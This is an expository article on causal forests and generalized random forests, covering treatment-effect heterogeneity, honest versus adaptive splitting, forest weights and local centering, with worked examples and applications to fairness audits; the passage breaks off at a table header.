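# Generalized random forests and causal forests: estimating treatment effects that vary, and their use in fairness audits

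## Conditional treatment effects, random forests and fairness audits

A causal forest is a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect differs between people with different characteristics. For each combination of characteristics, it returns an estimated effect and a confidence interval, a range showing how uncertain the estimate is. It is one of the generalized random forests, which adapt the random forest, a popular prediction algorithm, to other statistical tasks. Researchers use causal forests to find out which patients benefit from a drug, for example, and some also use them to study fairness. In many of those fairness studies, the "treatment" is a person's race or sex, and the estimated effect is a gap in pay, hiring or risk scores between otherwise similar people.

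### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define an effect by comparing two outcomes for the same person. Let W = 1 if the person receives the treatment and W = 0 if not. Y(1) is the outcome the person would have with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it, and the person's own effect is Y(1) − Y(0). The data contain only one of the two, because each person either received the treatment or did not. Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, a tutorial on causal forests, give three imaginary patients, with 1 for healthy and 0 for sick:

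| Patient | Received treatment | Y(1) | Y(0) | Outcome in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The treatment does nothing for patient 1, cures patient 3, and would have cured patient 2. No real dataset has both potential-outcome columns, so an analyst would never learn that last fact. Using this notation also means assuming that one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the treatment. That assumption fails if, for example, a patient in behavioral therapy passes on what she has learned to an untreated member of her support group.

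Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average over a population. For the three patients, it is two thirds. In a randomized trial, we can estimate it by subtracting the average outcome in the untreated group from the average outcome in the treated group. This works because chance alone decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups are alike, on average, in everything else. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) works through the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine trial, in which 9 of 19,965 vaccinated people and 169 of 20,172 people given a placebo got Covid-19. The vaccine therefore cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points over the trial.

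Without randomization, the same subtraction can mislead. In another of their examples, smoking marijuana has no effect on how long people live, but people who smoke it also drink more. Smokers die younger than non-smokers because of the drinking, so the whole gap is selection bias.

### The conditional average treatment effect

An average of zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. As Sverdrup and colleagues recount, several studies of suicidal patients in emergency departments detected no average effect of hospitalization on later suicidal behavior. A later observational study then found one group of patients whom hospitalization helped and another whom it harmed. The quantity that captures such differences is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

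τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X stands for the covariates, which are the other recorded characteristics of each person. Lowercase x stands for one particular profile, such as a 55-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 120 and no past trauma. The CATE is the average effect among people who share that profile.

The CATE, τ(x), is an average over people with the same covariates x, and it can differ from the effect on every one of them. Suppose ten patients have the same profile. The treatment cures two of them, makes one ill who would otherwise have been well, and changes nothing for the other seven. The CATE is (2 − 1)/10 = 0.1, but no patient in the group has an effect of 0.1. If the treatment instead cured one of the ten and changed nothing for the other nine, the CATE would also be 0.1, so even a perfect estimate of τ(x) could not distinguish the two cases. Adding covariates makes the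 groups narrower but does not remove the problem. The literature is loose about this distinction (the tutorial itself uses the phrase "individual-level estimates"). The distinction matters less for treatment decisions, because if x is all that a doctor knows about a patient, the best available rule is to treat those whose τ(x) is large enough. It matters more for a claim that an employer wronged one named applicant, where τ(x) is weaker evidence because it describes the average effect among similar applicants.

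### Unconfoundedness, the propensity score and overlap

Outside a randomized trial, estimates of τ(x) usually rest on unconfoundedness, the assumption that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among people with the same covariates, or {Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ W | X. Wager (2024) explains this in the textbook draft *Causal Inference* with a hypothetical program that pays teenagers not to smoke. The program picks participants at random within each city, but picks a larger share of teenagers in Geneva, where more of them smoke anyway.

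| | Smokers among the paid | Smokers among the unpaid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto | 5 of 157 (3.2%) | 122 of 2,484 (4.9%) | −1.7 points |
| Geneva | 350 of 931 (37.6%) | 1,979 of 4,257 (46.5%) | −8.9 points |
| Both together | 355 of 1,088 (32.6%) | 2,101 of 6,741 (31.2%) | +1.5 points |

The payments reduce smoking in each city, yet the pooled row makes them look harmful. Unconfoundedness holds here if X includes the city and fails if the analyst leaves the city out. Averaging the two city estimates in proportion to the number of teenagers gives the right answer, a reduction of about 6.5 points. (Wager's own pooled table has 401 paid smokers where the cities add up to 355, apparently a slip. The reversal appears either way.)

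The propensity score, e(x), is the probability of being treated given the covariates. In the example it is about 0.06 in Palo Alto and 0.18 in Geneva. The score adds little with a single covariate but is valuable with fifty, because Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that, under unconfoundedness, comparing people with equal propensity scores removes the same bias as comparing people with equal covariates.

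Overlap is the condition that e(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every profile, so that every kind of person could appear in both groups. If a hospital admitted every suicidal patient with severe thought disturbance, analysts could not learn from its records how admission affects such patients, because there would be no similar patients who weren't admitted. Analysts can check overlap by looking for estimates of e(x) close to 0 or 1. They cannot check unconfoundedness in this way, because it concerns outcomes missing from the data, so they must justify it using what they know about how people came to be treated.

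Randomly assigning treatment makes unconfoundedness true by design, and giving every kind of person some chance of landing in either group ensures overlap. The experimenter also knows e(x) and doesn't have to estimate it. The chance of treatment can differ between people. In one American study of phone calls urging people to vote, it ranged from 1% to 15% depending on the state and how close the local election was. Race and sex can't be assigned at random, so an audit that takes one of them as the treatment has to argue for unconfoundedness, and overlap can fail wherever the groups' records differ sharply.

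### Regression trees and random forests

The "forest" in the name refers to the random forest, an algorithm that predicts outcomes using regression trees. A regression tree sorts people into groups and predicts the average outcome of each group. To form the groups, the algorithm tries every covariate and every cut point, keeps the split that most reduces the squared error of the predictions, and then repeats the search inside each group. When Chernozhukov and colleagues grow a tree on wage data, it first splits people by whether they have a college degree, predicting $20 an hour for graduates and $13 for everyone else. It then splits graduates at 9.5 years of experience, predicting $17 below that point and $24 above it. It splits non-graduates at 14 years and predicts $12 for those with less experience.

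The groups at the bottom of the tree are its leaves. A new worker's predicted wage is the average wage in the leaf reached by following the splits. A third round of splits on the same data uses sex, high-school graduation and living in the South. More rounds capture finer patterns but leave fewer people in each leaf, which makes the averages noisier. Here, two rounds predicted wages better than one or three for workers not used to build the tree.

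Leo Breiman proposed the random forest in 2001 to reduce that noise. It grows many trees, each on its own random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. At each split, the algorithm may choose only among a random selection of the covariates. Breiman used bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement and about as large as the original data; causal forests use smaller subsamples. The trees are deep, so each one has little systematic error but a lot of noise, and averaging cancels much of the noise as long as the trees differ. The random choice of covariates helps make them differ. Without it, nearly every tree on the wage data would split first on the college degree.

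### From predicting outcomes to estimating effects

A forest of this kind groups people with similar outcomes, who may not have similar treatment effects. Suppose a training program adds $5 an hour to the wages of workers under 25 and nothing to anyone else's, regardless of schooling. A forest that predicts wages would still make its early splits on college degrees, because graduates earn more with or without the program, but those splits don't help identify who benefits from it. An analyst can't simply train the forest to predict the effect instead of the wage, because the data don't include each person's effect.

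One workaround is to fit one model to the treated people and another to the untreated, and subtract the predictions. The difference can be a poor estimate of the effect even when each model predicts well. Wager simulates 4,000 people whose true treatment effect is zero below a certain threshold and one above it. The people above the threshold are also more likely to get the treatment, and tend to have better outcomes even without it. Two separately fitted penalized regressions vastly overstated how much the effect grows, because each simplified the outcome differently and the mismatch showed up as a treatment effect. A method that first removed what the covariates predict about both outcome and treatment gave noisy estimates of about the right size. The modern causal forest also removes these predictions first.

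Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, changed the single tree so that it splits where treatment effects differ. They also made it "honest" by choosing the splits with one part of the data and estimating the effects with another. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, averaged many such trees into the first causal forest. They proved that, under stated conditions, its estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true τ(x) in large samples, which justifies a confidence interval. This proof matters more than it would for a prediction method, because held-out data contain outcomes to check predictions against but not the true effects.

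Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, then extended the approach to any quantity defined by a moment equation, in which some function of the data averages to zero at the quantity's true value. The causal forest became a special case. They tailored the splits to each question because different effects can vary with different characteristics. In medicine, for example, a treatment's effect on long-term survival might vary with smoking habits, and its effect on the length of a hospital stay with the hospital's size and location. The journal versions of the three papers date from 2016, 2018 and 2019.

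Most applied work can use grf, a free package for the programming language R that implements these forests. Its project page, grf-labs' *generalized random forests*, also lists versions of the forests for survival times and for several treatments at once. Balamuta (2026), in *Metrics for grf version 2.6.1*, dates grf's first release on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, to July 2017 and counts 27 releases.

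### Three questions a fairness audit can ask

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law or an ethical norm restricts unequal treatment. A fairness audit checks whether decisions, scores or outcomes disadvantage a protected group. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, stresses that there is no single test for this. Passing one test does not prove that a system is fair, and an audit's findings depend heavily on the question it is designed to answer.

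A fairness audit may check only whether outcomes differ between groups. A firm that pays women less than men on average has a pay gap, whatever the reason. Measuring that gap requires only the average pay of each group and no causal assumptions, so there is no reason to use a causal forest.

An audit may instead ask whether the attribute causes the difference. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this by answering job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. But they randomized names, not race, and critics have asked whether employers were reacting to race or to the social class that the names suggested. An auditor who has only ordinary records can make the attribute the treatment W and estimate τ(x), the gap between groups among people with the same covariates.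 Philosophers and social scientists dispute whether that gap should be called an effect of race, and the answer depends partly on which covariates are included in X.

A third kind of audit tests whether some other treatment works differently for each group. Imagine a journal that decides at random which submissions its referees will review without seeing the authors' names. The treatment is hiding the names, and the audit compares its effect on papers by women with its effect on papers by men. Sex is used only to group the papers, so it belongs in X. This avoids the dispute over whether attributes can be causes, because the editor can change the reviewing policy and the audit estimates what that change would do.

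Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a program that raises everyone's pay by $2 an hour has the same effect on men and women but leaves the pay gap between them unchanged. In grf, switching from the causal question about sex to the question about the program requires naming a different column as W. The software will fit a forest either way, even when unconfoundedness is plausible for the program but not for sex.

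## How a causal tree splits the data, and why splitting is made honest

A causal tree grows like a regression tree, except that it favors splits that separate large treatment effects from small ones, rather than high outcomes from low ones.

### Scoring a split

Suppose the treatment is a training program, the outcome is whether a person finds a job (1) or doesn't (0), and one group in the tree, the parent, has 200 people. A candidate split, such as people under 40 versus those 40 and over, divides the parent into two children. In each child, the algorithm estimates the effect as the treated people's average outcome minus the untreated people's. Wager and Athey justify this by treating each leaf as a small randomized experiment, which is reasonable if unconfoundedness holds and the people in the leaf have similar covariates.

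The subtraction needs both treated and untreated people, so the algorithm rejects any split that leaves a child with too few of either. Athey and Imbens required 25 of each in their simulations of single trees. Wager and Athey, who average over many trees, allowed leaves with only one of each.

Among the remaining candidates, the algorithm looks for the largest value of

Δ = (n₁n₂ / n_P²) × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²

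where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two children, n_P is the number in the parent, and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are the estimated effects. The squared difference rewards splits that pull the effects apart. The factor in front of it is largest, at 0.25, when the children are equal in size, and it shrinks as the split becomes lopsided. Here are two candidates for the 200 people:

| | Sizes of the children | Estimated effects | n₁n₂/n_P² | Squared difference | Δ |
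|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 100 and 100 | 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.0064 | 0.0016 |
| Split B | 20 and 180 | 0.25 and 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.0441 | 0.0040 |

Split B has a much larger Δ than Split A, but its large estimated effect comes from only 20 people. Suppose 8 of them took the program and 4 of those found jobs, while 3 of the 12 who didn't take it found jobs. The estimated effect is 50% minus 25%, or 0.25. If one of the four successful trainees had stayed unemployed, the estimate would have been 0.125, Δ would have fallen to about 0.0007, and the tree would have used Split A instead.

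### Why a large Δ reduces error

A tree gives everyone in a leaf the same estimate, so it makes an error for each person whose τ(x) differs from the leaf's average effect. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, work out how much a split reduces this error. Within any group, the average squared error is the average of τ(x)² minus the square of the group's average effect. Splitting the group doesn't change the average of τ(x)² over all its members, so only the squared group averages matter. If the children hold shares p₁ and p₂ of the parent and have true average effects τ₁ and τ₂, the error falls by

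p₁τ₁² + p₂τ₂² − (p₁τ₁ + p₂τ₂)² = p₁p₂(τ₁ − τ₂)²

Δ is the same expression with estimates in place of the true values. If the estimates for Split A were exactly right, the split would reduce the average squared error by 0.0016.

Athey and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers quantities other than treatment effects. For a small enough parent, the children's expected error equals a term that no split can change, minus the expected value of Δ, plus smaller terms that include the effect of sampling noise. (In practice grf maximizes a faster, gradient-based approximation of Δ.)

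Noise raises Δ on average even when the true effects are identical. If half the people in each child are treated and the outcome has variance σ², the average Δ from noise alone is 4σ²/n_P. A yes-or-no outcome that happens to slightly more than a quarter of people has a variance of 0.2, so in a parent of 200 this average is 0.8/200, or 0.004. A split on an irrelevant covariate would therefore, on average, score about as well as Split B. The algorithm also compares many splits and keeps the one with the highest score, which can be well above the average.

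### Athey and Imbens's penalty for variance

Athey and Imbens subtract a charge for noise from the score. Their trees maximize

(1/N_tr) Σᵢ τ̂(Xᵢ)² − (1/N_tr + 1/N_est) Σ_leaves [S²_treated/p + S²_untreated/(1 − p)]

N_tr is the number of people used to build the tree, and N_est is the number in a separate sample used to estimate the effects. S² is the variance of outcomes among the treated or the untreated people in a leaf, and p is the share of people treated. The first sum rises by about Δ with each split. In the penalty, the 1/N_tr part corrects for the noise that inflates the squared estimates, and the 1/N_est part accounts for the noise in the final estimates.

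Suppose the 200 people are the whole training sample, the estimation sample has another 200, half of each sample is treated, and the outcome variance is 0.2 everywhere. Each leaf then adds (2/200) × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.008 to the penalty. A split adds one leaf, so it is worthwhile only if its Δ exceeds 0.008. Neither A nor B meets this threshold, so the tree does not split the 200 people. The penalty per leaf is the same for lopsided and even splits, so it does not favor A over B.

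The penalty can also favor a split when the two children have the same effect. In a study of wages, for example, splitting by education groups people with similar pay, which reduces the variance in each leaf. This makes the effect estimates more precise, but Δ does not measure that gain.

The penalty becomes too weak as the tree grows. Early splits tend to group people with similar extreme outcomes, so the variance within a leaf looks smaller in the training data than it would in a new sample. Athey and Imbens therefore also prune their trees by cross-validation, checking them against data left out when building them. Wager and Athey dropped the penalty from their forests and relied on averaging over many deep trees. Athey and colleagues also left it out of their criterion, though they suggest that including it might make the trees more stable.

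### What fresh data does to the estimate

Suppose the program actually raises everyone's chance of finding a job by 0.06. The estimate of 0.25 in Split B's small child is then due to luck. If the analyst draws another 200 people from the same population, about 20 of them will fall in the small child. Say 9 of these took the program and 11 did not, and 3 people in each group found jobs. The new estimate is 33% minus 27%, or 0.06.

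A different sample could have given 0.25 again, or −0.10, because the standard error with so few people is about 0.2. Fresh data doesn't make a small group's estimate precise, but over many fresh samples the estimates average 0.06, because chance variation in the new data didn't influence the choice of split. The original estimate was likely to be too extreme because the algorithm chose the split for its extreme estimate.

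Athey and Imbens demonstrate the bias with a covariate that has only two values, L and R, and a rule that splits the data if the estimated difference between L and R exceeds a threshold. The estimated difference is right on average across all samples, but too large on average among those the rule splits. For example, if the true difference is zero and both the standard error and the threshold are 0.10, the rule splits about 16% of samples, and the average estimated difference in those samples is 0.15. More candidate splits make the bias worse.

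This is a form of selection bias that comes from how the splits are chosen. It occurs even in a perfectly randomized trial, unlike the bias in the marijuana example, which came from differences between the people who smoked and those who didn't.

### Honest splitting

Honest splitting removes this bias by using each person's outcome either to choose splits or to estimate the effect in a leaf, but never both. Wager and Athey call a tree built this way honest. Trees that use the same outcomes for both tasks are called adaptive. "Honest" refers only to this handling of the data, so an honest tree can still be badly wrong if unconfoundedness fails.

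Wager and Athey's main procedure draws a random subsample and divides it into two halves. The algorithm chooses every split using the outcomes in the first half. It may use the covariates and treatments of people in the second half, but not their outcomes, for instance to make sure that each leaf will contain enough treated and untreated people. Once the tree is complete, the algorithm sorts the second half into the leaves and subtracts the untreated mean from the treated mean in each one. *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) notes that a 50/50 division is the usual practice. Both grf and EconML, a similar Python package, use honest splitting by default.

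*Geodesic Causal Forests* (2026) divides the data into three samples. It uses the first to fit preliminary models (including the propensity score), the second to choose the splits, and the third to estimate the effects. When a leaf contains nobody from the third sample, the method uses the nearest larger group above it in the tree.

Wager and Athey also describe an honest tree that doesn't require dividing the data. It chooses splits that predict who gets the treatment, without using outcomes, and then estimates the effects from everyone's outcomes. This helps make treated and untreated people comparable within each leaf, but the splits are no longer chosen to find where the effect varies.

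In a randomized trial, the estimate in an honest leaf is right on average for the people in that leaf, however the algorithm chose its boundaries, so an ordinary confidence interval for a difference in means is valid. Athey and Imbens checked this in three simulated settings with 2, 10 and 20 covariates. The 90% intervals from their honest causal trees contained the true effect 89% to 90% of the time, while those from adaptive trees contained it only 80% to 85% of the time.

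### What honesty costs

An honest tree has less data both for finding splits and for estimating effects. In Athey and Imbens's simulations, adaptive trees that used all 1,000 people for both tasks had a mean squared error 7% to 24% lower than honest trees that used 500 for each. Athey and Imbens describe the loss of accuracy as not much of a sacrifice, which is fair for 7% but less so for 24%.

Wager and Athey reply that a forest wastes no data, because it divides the people again for every tree. Someone whose outcome helps choose the splits in one tree helps estimate the effects in another. Hou and Fernández-Loría show that, in a large sample, averaging over many trees makes up for the smaller estimation samples. But each tree still chooses its splits with half of its data, and if the trees miss a real difference, averaging them does not recover it.

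They separate the error for a person with covariates x into two parts:

τ̂(leaf) − τ(x) = [τ(leaf) − τ(x)] + [τ̂(leaf) − τ(leaf)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from using a group's average effect in place of τ(x). The second is the estimation error, which comes from measuring that average imperfectly. Honesty makes the estimation error zero on average. It can increase the approximation error, because a tree with less data for choosing splits forms worse groups.

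They illustrate the trade-off with a tree that makes a single split. Every covariate is a coin flip, and so is the treatment. The effect is θ for people with X₁ = 1 and −θ for people with X₁ = 0, and all the other covariates are irrelevant. The tree splits on whichever covariate shows the largest difference in estimated effects. Consider a person whose true effect is θ:

- An honest tree estimates θ on average if it splits on X₁, and zero on average if it splits on anything else. Overall, its average estimate is θ times the probability of choosing X₁, which is always too low.
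- An adaptive tree has twice as much data for choosing, so it picks X₁ more often. When it does, it overestimates the effect, for the reason that Athey and Imbens gave. When it picks another covariate, its errors cancel out on average.

Hou and Fernández-Loría prove that the adaptive tree's average estimate is also below θ, but closer to it than the honest tree's. For example, let θ be 0.10 and let there be one irrelevant covariate. If the full sample is large enough for the adaptive tree to split on X₁ 85% of the time, the honest tree, which chooses its split using half the sample, will do so about 73% of the time. The honest tree's estimates then average 0.073. The adaptive tree's estimates average about 0.11 when it splits on X₁ and zero when it doesn't, or 0.094 overall, because overestimating θ in the first case partly makes up for missing it in the second.

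The adaptive tree can have a lower average error and still be less accurate, because its estimates may vary more from sample to sample. Hou and Fernández-Loría therefore compared the two methods on data from a 2016 competition for causal estimators. The competition's organizers took real covariates from a study of infant health and simulated the outcomes, so the true τ(x) is known for everyone. The researchers kept the 7,500 datasets in which the effect varies, each with 4,802 people and 58 covariates. In each dataset, they reassigned treatment by coin flip, trained honest and adaptive forests on 4,000 people, and tested them on the other 802. They then excluded 496 datasets in which neither forest detected any variation in the effect, leaving 7,004 for the comparison.

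The adaptive forest was more accurate in about 75% of the datasets. The honest forest varied less from sample to sample but had a larger systematic error. Which difference mattered more depended on the strength of the signal, meaning how much the true effects vary relative to the random variation in outcomes. In the tenth of the datasets with the weakest signal, the honest forest did better and could match the adaptive one with about 7% less data. With stronger signals, the adaptive forest did better, and the honest forest needed up to 27% more data to match it. Both percentages are shares of the 4,000 training cases. At the upper end, an adaptive forest trained on roughly 2,900 people beat an honest forest trained on 4,000.

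The difference was usually smaller than those figures suggest. Always choosing the honest forest explained, on average, 3.4 percentage points less of the variation in true effects than choosing the better of the two forests each time. Always choosing the adaptive forest explained 1.4 points less. The adaptive forest was the wrong choice less often, but its worst failures were considerably more severe.

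Treatment in the benchmark was random and split the sample evenly, whereas a fairness audit of race or sex usually compares groups of unequal size with different covariates. Honesty may reduce accuracy more in an audit if the protected group is small. The result still gives good reason not to assume that honesty improves accuracy. Hou and Fernández-Loría reviewed 45 studies that used causal trees or forests and found that 22 reported using honesty, 14 gave a reason for it, and only 2 considered that it might reduce accuracy.

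### When accuracy should decide, and when inference should

The main argument for honesty, which Hou and Fernández-Loría accept, is that it allows valid confidence intervals and tests. Wager and Athey present evidence that adaptive forests with small leaves can fit outliers so closely that their estimates near the edges of the data don't converge to the true value, however large the sample. Earlier work had shown that adaptive forests with larger leaves do converge, but it did not rule out a bias that shrinks more slowly than the noise. Such a bias would center an interval of the usual width in the wrong place.

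Honesty alone does not guarantee a valid interval. Chernozhukov and colleagues list it as one of five conditions on how the forest is built, and warn that analysts typically violate some of these conditions when they tune a forest by cross-validation. Honesty also does not prevent lopsided splits like Split B. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) derives limits on the accuracy of single trees with and without honesty.

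If the purpose is to decide whom to treat, the choice between an honest and an adaptive forest should depend on accuracy. A job center with places for 500 trainees needs to find the people who will benefit most and has little use for an interval around each estimate. It can fit both forests to data from a randomized trial and compare them on people left out of the fitting. No one can observe those people's true effects, so the center uses a transformed version of their outcomes that equals the effect on average. Because that comparison is noisy, Hou and Fernández-Loría suggest keeping the honest forest unless the adaptive forest's error is lower by at least one standard error. On their benchmark, this rule did slightly better on average than always using the adaptive forest, and it avoided most of the worst failures. They add that when the signal is weak enough to favor honesty, it may be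 too weak for any causal forest to be useful.

A forest should be honest if it will be used to make claims about the size of an effect. Suppose an auditor searches a company's records and reports that the pay gap between men and women is widest among part-time staff over 50. The algorithm may have considered hundreds of groups before finding that one. If the tree was adaptive, the company could fairly object that the gap looks large because the algorithm searched for large gaps. The auditor can answer this objection by using an honest tree, which estimates the gap from people whose data were not used to choose the group. Athey and Imbens proposed honest trees for this use, as a complement to pre-analysis plans, in which researchers commit to their subgroups before seeing the data.

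An analyst who needs to rank people and also to report tests and confidence intervals can fit an adaptive forest for the ranking and an honest one for the rest, as Hou and Fernández-Loría suggest. The intervals apply only to the honest forest's estimates.

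## How a generalized random forest combines trees into an effect estimate

In Athey and colleagues' generalized random forest, the trees only determine how much each person in the data counts toward the estimate at x. The algorithm then makes a single estimate from the weighted data. Earlier methods averaged the trees' results instead: Breiman's forest averages their predictions, and Wager and Athey's first causal forest averaged their effect estimates.

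### Forest weights

To estimate the effect for a profile x, the algorithm sends x down every tree and finds the people who share its leaf. Each tree divides a weight of 1 equally among them. A person's forest weight is the average of these shares over all B trees:

αᵢ(x) = (1/B) Σ_b 1{Xᵢ ∈ L_b(x)} / |L_b(x)|

L_b(x) is the leaf of tree b that contains x, |L_b(x)| is the number of people in that leaf, and 1{…} equals 1 for people in the leaf and 0 for everyone else.

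For example, a forest might have two trees. In the first, x shares a leaf with Ana and Ben, who get 1/2 each. In the second, it shares a leaf with Ana, Carla, Dev and Eve, who get 1/4 each. Ana's forest weight is the average of 1/2 and 1/4, or 0.375. Ben's is 0.25, and the other three have 0.125 each. The weights sum to 1. Ana counts most because she is in both leaves, and Ben counts more than Carla because his leaf is smaller.

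Statisticians weighted neighbors long before forests, usually with a fixed formula called a kernel, which gives more weight to people whose covariates are closer to x. Kernels work well with two or three covariates but badly with many. If covariates are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, a window covering a fifth of each range contains 4% of people when there are two covariates. With 20 covariates, it contains about one person in 100 trillion. Forest weights avoid much of this problem because the trees learn which covariates matter. If they split often on age and rarely on height, two people of the same age will share many leaves even if one is much taller.

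### Solving one equation at x

The weights can serve many kinds of estimate. Athey and colleagues cover any quantity θ(x) that solves a moment equation

E[ψ(O) | X = x] = 0

O is a person's data other than the covariates, such as the outcome and the treatment. The function ψ depends on θ(x), and sometimes on a second unknown, ν(x), that the analyst must estimate only to get θ(x). For an average outcome, ψ(O) is Y − θ(x), which averages zero only when θ(x) is the mean.

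The data may contain nobody whose covariates equal x exactly, so the forest replaces the average in this equation with a weighted average over everyone:

Σᵢ αᵢ(x) ψ(Oᵢ) = 0

The estimate is the value of θ(x) that solves the weighted estimating equation or, if no value solves it exactly, the one that brings the equation's weighted sum closest to zero. For an average outcome, the solution is the weighted mean of Y, which equals the average of the trees' predictions. Breiman's regression forest is therefore a special case.

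The choice matters for most other quantities, because solving a moment equation with little data often gives a biased answer. Suppose that offering people a training course raises their weekly pay by $20 and their time in training by 10 hours, so each hour of training is worth $2 a week. A tree estimates this value by dividing the difference in pay by the difference in training time. Say every tree gets the $20 right, but half the trees estimate 5 hours and half estimate 15. Their answers are $4 and $1.33 per hour, which average to $2.67. Adding more trees doesn't correct this, because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates. Combining the data before dividing gives an average of 10 hours and the correct answer of $2. In real data, the combined figure still has some noise, but much less than a single leaf.

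The full procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the data without replacement.
2. Divide the subsample at random into two halves, for honest splitting.
3. Grow a tree using only the first half.
4. Send x down the tree and find the people from the second half who share its leaf.
5. Divide a weight of 1 equally among them, and add each person's share to a running total.
6. After repeating steps 1 to 5 for all B trees, divide the totals by B and solve the weighted moment equation.

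The trees don't depend on x, so an analyst can grow the forest once and reuse it for every profile. For each new profile, the analyst only has to find the neighbors, add up the weights and solve the equation.

### The causal forest as a weighted regression

For a treatment effect, the moment equation comes from a straight-line model, Y = c(x) + τ(x)W + error, which only has to hold for people near x. The errors should average zero, and they should be unrelated to treatment. These are two conditions for two unknowns, the intercept c(x) and the effect τ(x). They are also the conditions that define ordinary least-squares regression, so solving them with forest weights amounts to running a weighted regression of outcome on treatment. The slope is

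τ̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − W̄)(Yᵢ − Ȳ) / Σᵢ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − W̄)²

where W̄ and Ȳ are the weighted averages of treatment and outcome. If treatment is yes or no, the slope equals the weighted average outcome of the treated minus that of the untreated. The same formula handles a treatment measured in amounts, such as hours of training, and then gives the effect of one more hour.

This estimate differs from the average of the trees' effect estimates. If a leaf has one treated person and nine untreated people, its estimate depends heavily on the treated person. Averaging over trees would give that estimate as much weight as one from a leaf with five of each. In the weighted regression, each person in the leaf, including the treated person, gets a tenth of the leaf's weight.

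### Local centering

The neighbors of x still differ, and those differences can bias the regression. Suppose half of them work in a city and half in the countryside. City workers earn $20 an hour, and 80% of them take a training program. Rural workers earn $10 an hour, and 20% of them take it. The program has no effect on anyone's pay, but the trainees earn $18 on average and the others $12, so the regression estimates an effect of $6.

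Separating city from rural workers would fix this, but the splitting rule doesn't particularly favor that split, because the effect is zero in both places.

Local centering removes the bias without needing that split. Before growing the causal forest, the algorithm uses two ordinary regression forests to predict each person's outcome and probability of treatment from the covariates. It then subtracts the predictions and works with the residuals. To see why this helps, write the outcome as

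Y = μ(X) + τ(X)W + error

where μ(X) is the average outcome without treatment. Among people with the same covariates, the average outcome is m(X) = μ(X) + τ(X)e(X), because a share e(X) of them are treated. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

Y − m(X) = τ(X)(W − e(X)) + error

The baseline μ(X), which made city workers look like successful trainees, cancels out. In the example, everyone earns exactly what the covariates predict, so the outcome residuals and the estimated effect are all zero.

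The economist Peter Robinson introduced this subtraction in 1988 for models in which the treatment effect is the same for everyone. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019) describes how it came to be used in forests. Xinkun Nie and Stefan Wager developed it into the R-learner, a general method for finding the function τ(X) that best predicts outcome residuals from treatment residuals. The causal forest in grf is a version of the R-learner that runs Robinson's regression separately at each x, using the forest weights.

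Here is the calculation for four workers with equal weights. The outcome residual is a worker's actual hourly pay minus their predicted hourly pay, in dollars.

| Worker | Took the program | Propensity score | Treatment residual | Outcome residual | Product | Treatment residual squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 2 | no | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
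| 3 | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 4 | no | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.04 |

The estimated effect is 3.2/1.04, or about $3.08 an hour. Workers 1 and 4 influence it most because their treatment was harder to predict. Worker 1 took the program despite having only a 40% chance of doing so, and worker 4 did not take it despite a 60% chance.

The predictions don't have to be perfect, because small errors in them largely cancel out of the final estimate. Statisticians call this property orthogonality. If the forest predicts pay of $19 and $11 for the city and rural workers instead of $20 and $10, the estimated effect is still zero as long as the propensity scores are right, because the pay errors are then unrelated to the treatment residuals. If the forest also puts the propensity scores at 70% and 30% instead of 80% and 20%, the estimate is about $0.59,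 about a tenth of the original error of $6.

In the same example, centering only the treatment would remove the bias, but centering only the outcome would shrink a true effect of $5 to $3.20. Centering the outcome as well as the treatment helps mainly by removing predictable differences in pay, which would otherwise add noise. Simulations in *What Makes Forest-Based Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators Work?* (Dandl, Haslinger and colleagues, 2022) support this. The paper compares causal forests with model-based forests, which skip the centering and instead estimate the baseline outcome and the effect together in every leaf. The two did about equally well in simulated randomized trials. When treatment depended on the covariates, centering the treatment was the main reason for good performance, and centering the outcome mattered less. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation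 for Observational Data using Model-based Forests* (2022), reports the best results for a hybrid that centers the treatment and allows splits on differences in either baseline outcomes or effects.

### How much centering helps

Athey and colleagues tested centering on simulated data in which they knew every true effect. The effect depended on two covariates and ranged from about 1 to 4. In some simulations, a third covariate raised the outcome and also changed the chance of treatment, which ranged from 25% to about 78%. The remaining covariates were irrelevant. They compared uncentered and centered forests with Wager and Athey's two earlier procedures, one of which chooses splits that separate effects and the other splits that predict treatment. These are the mean squared errors, multiplied by 10, with 20 covariates and 1,600 observations:

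| What the simulation contained | Earlier procedure, splits on effects | Earlier procedure, splits on treatment | Uncentered forest | Centered forest |
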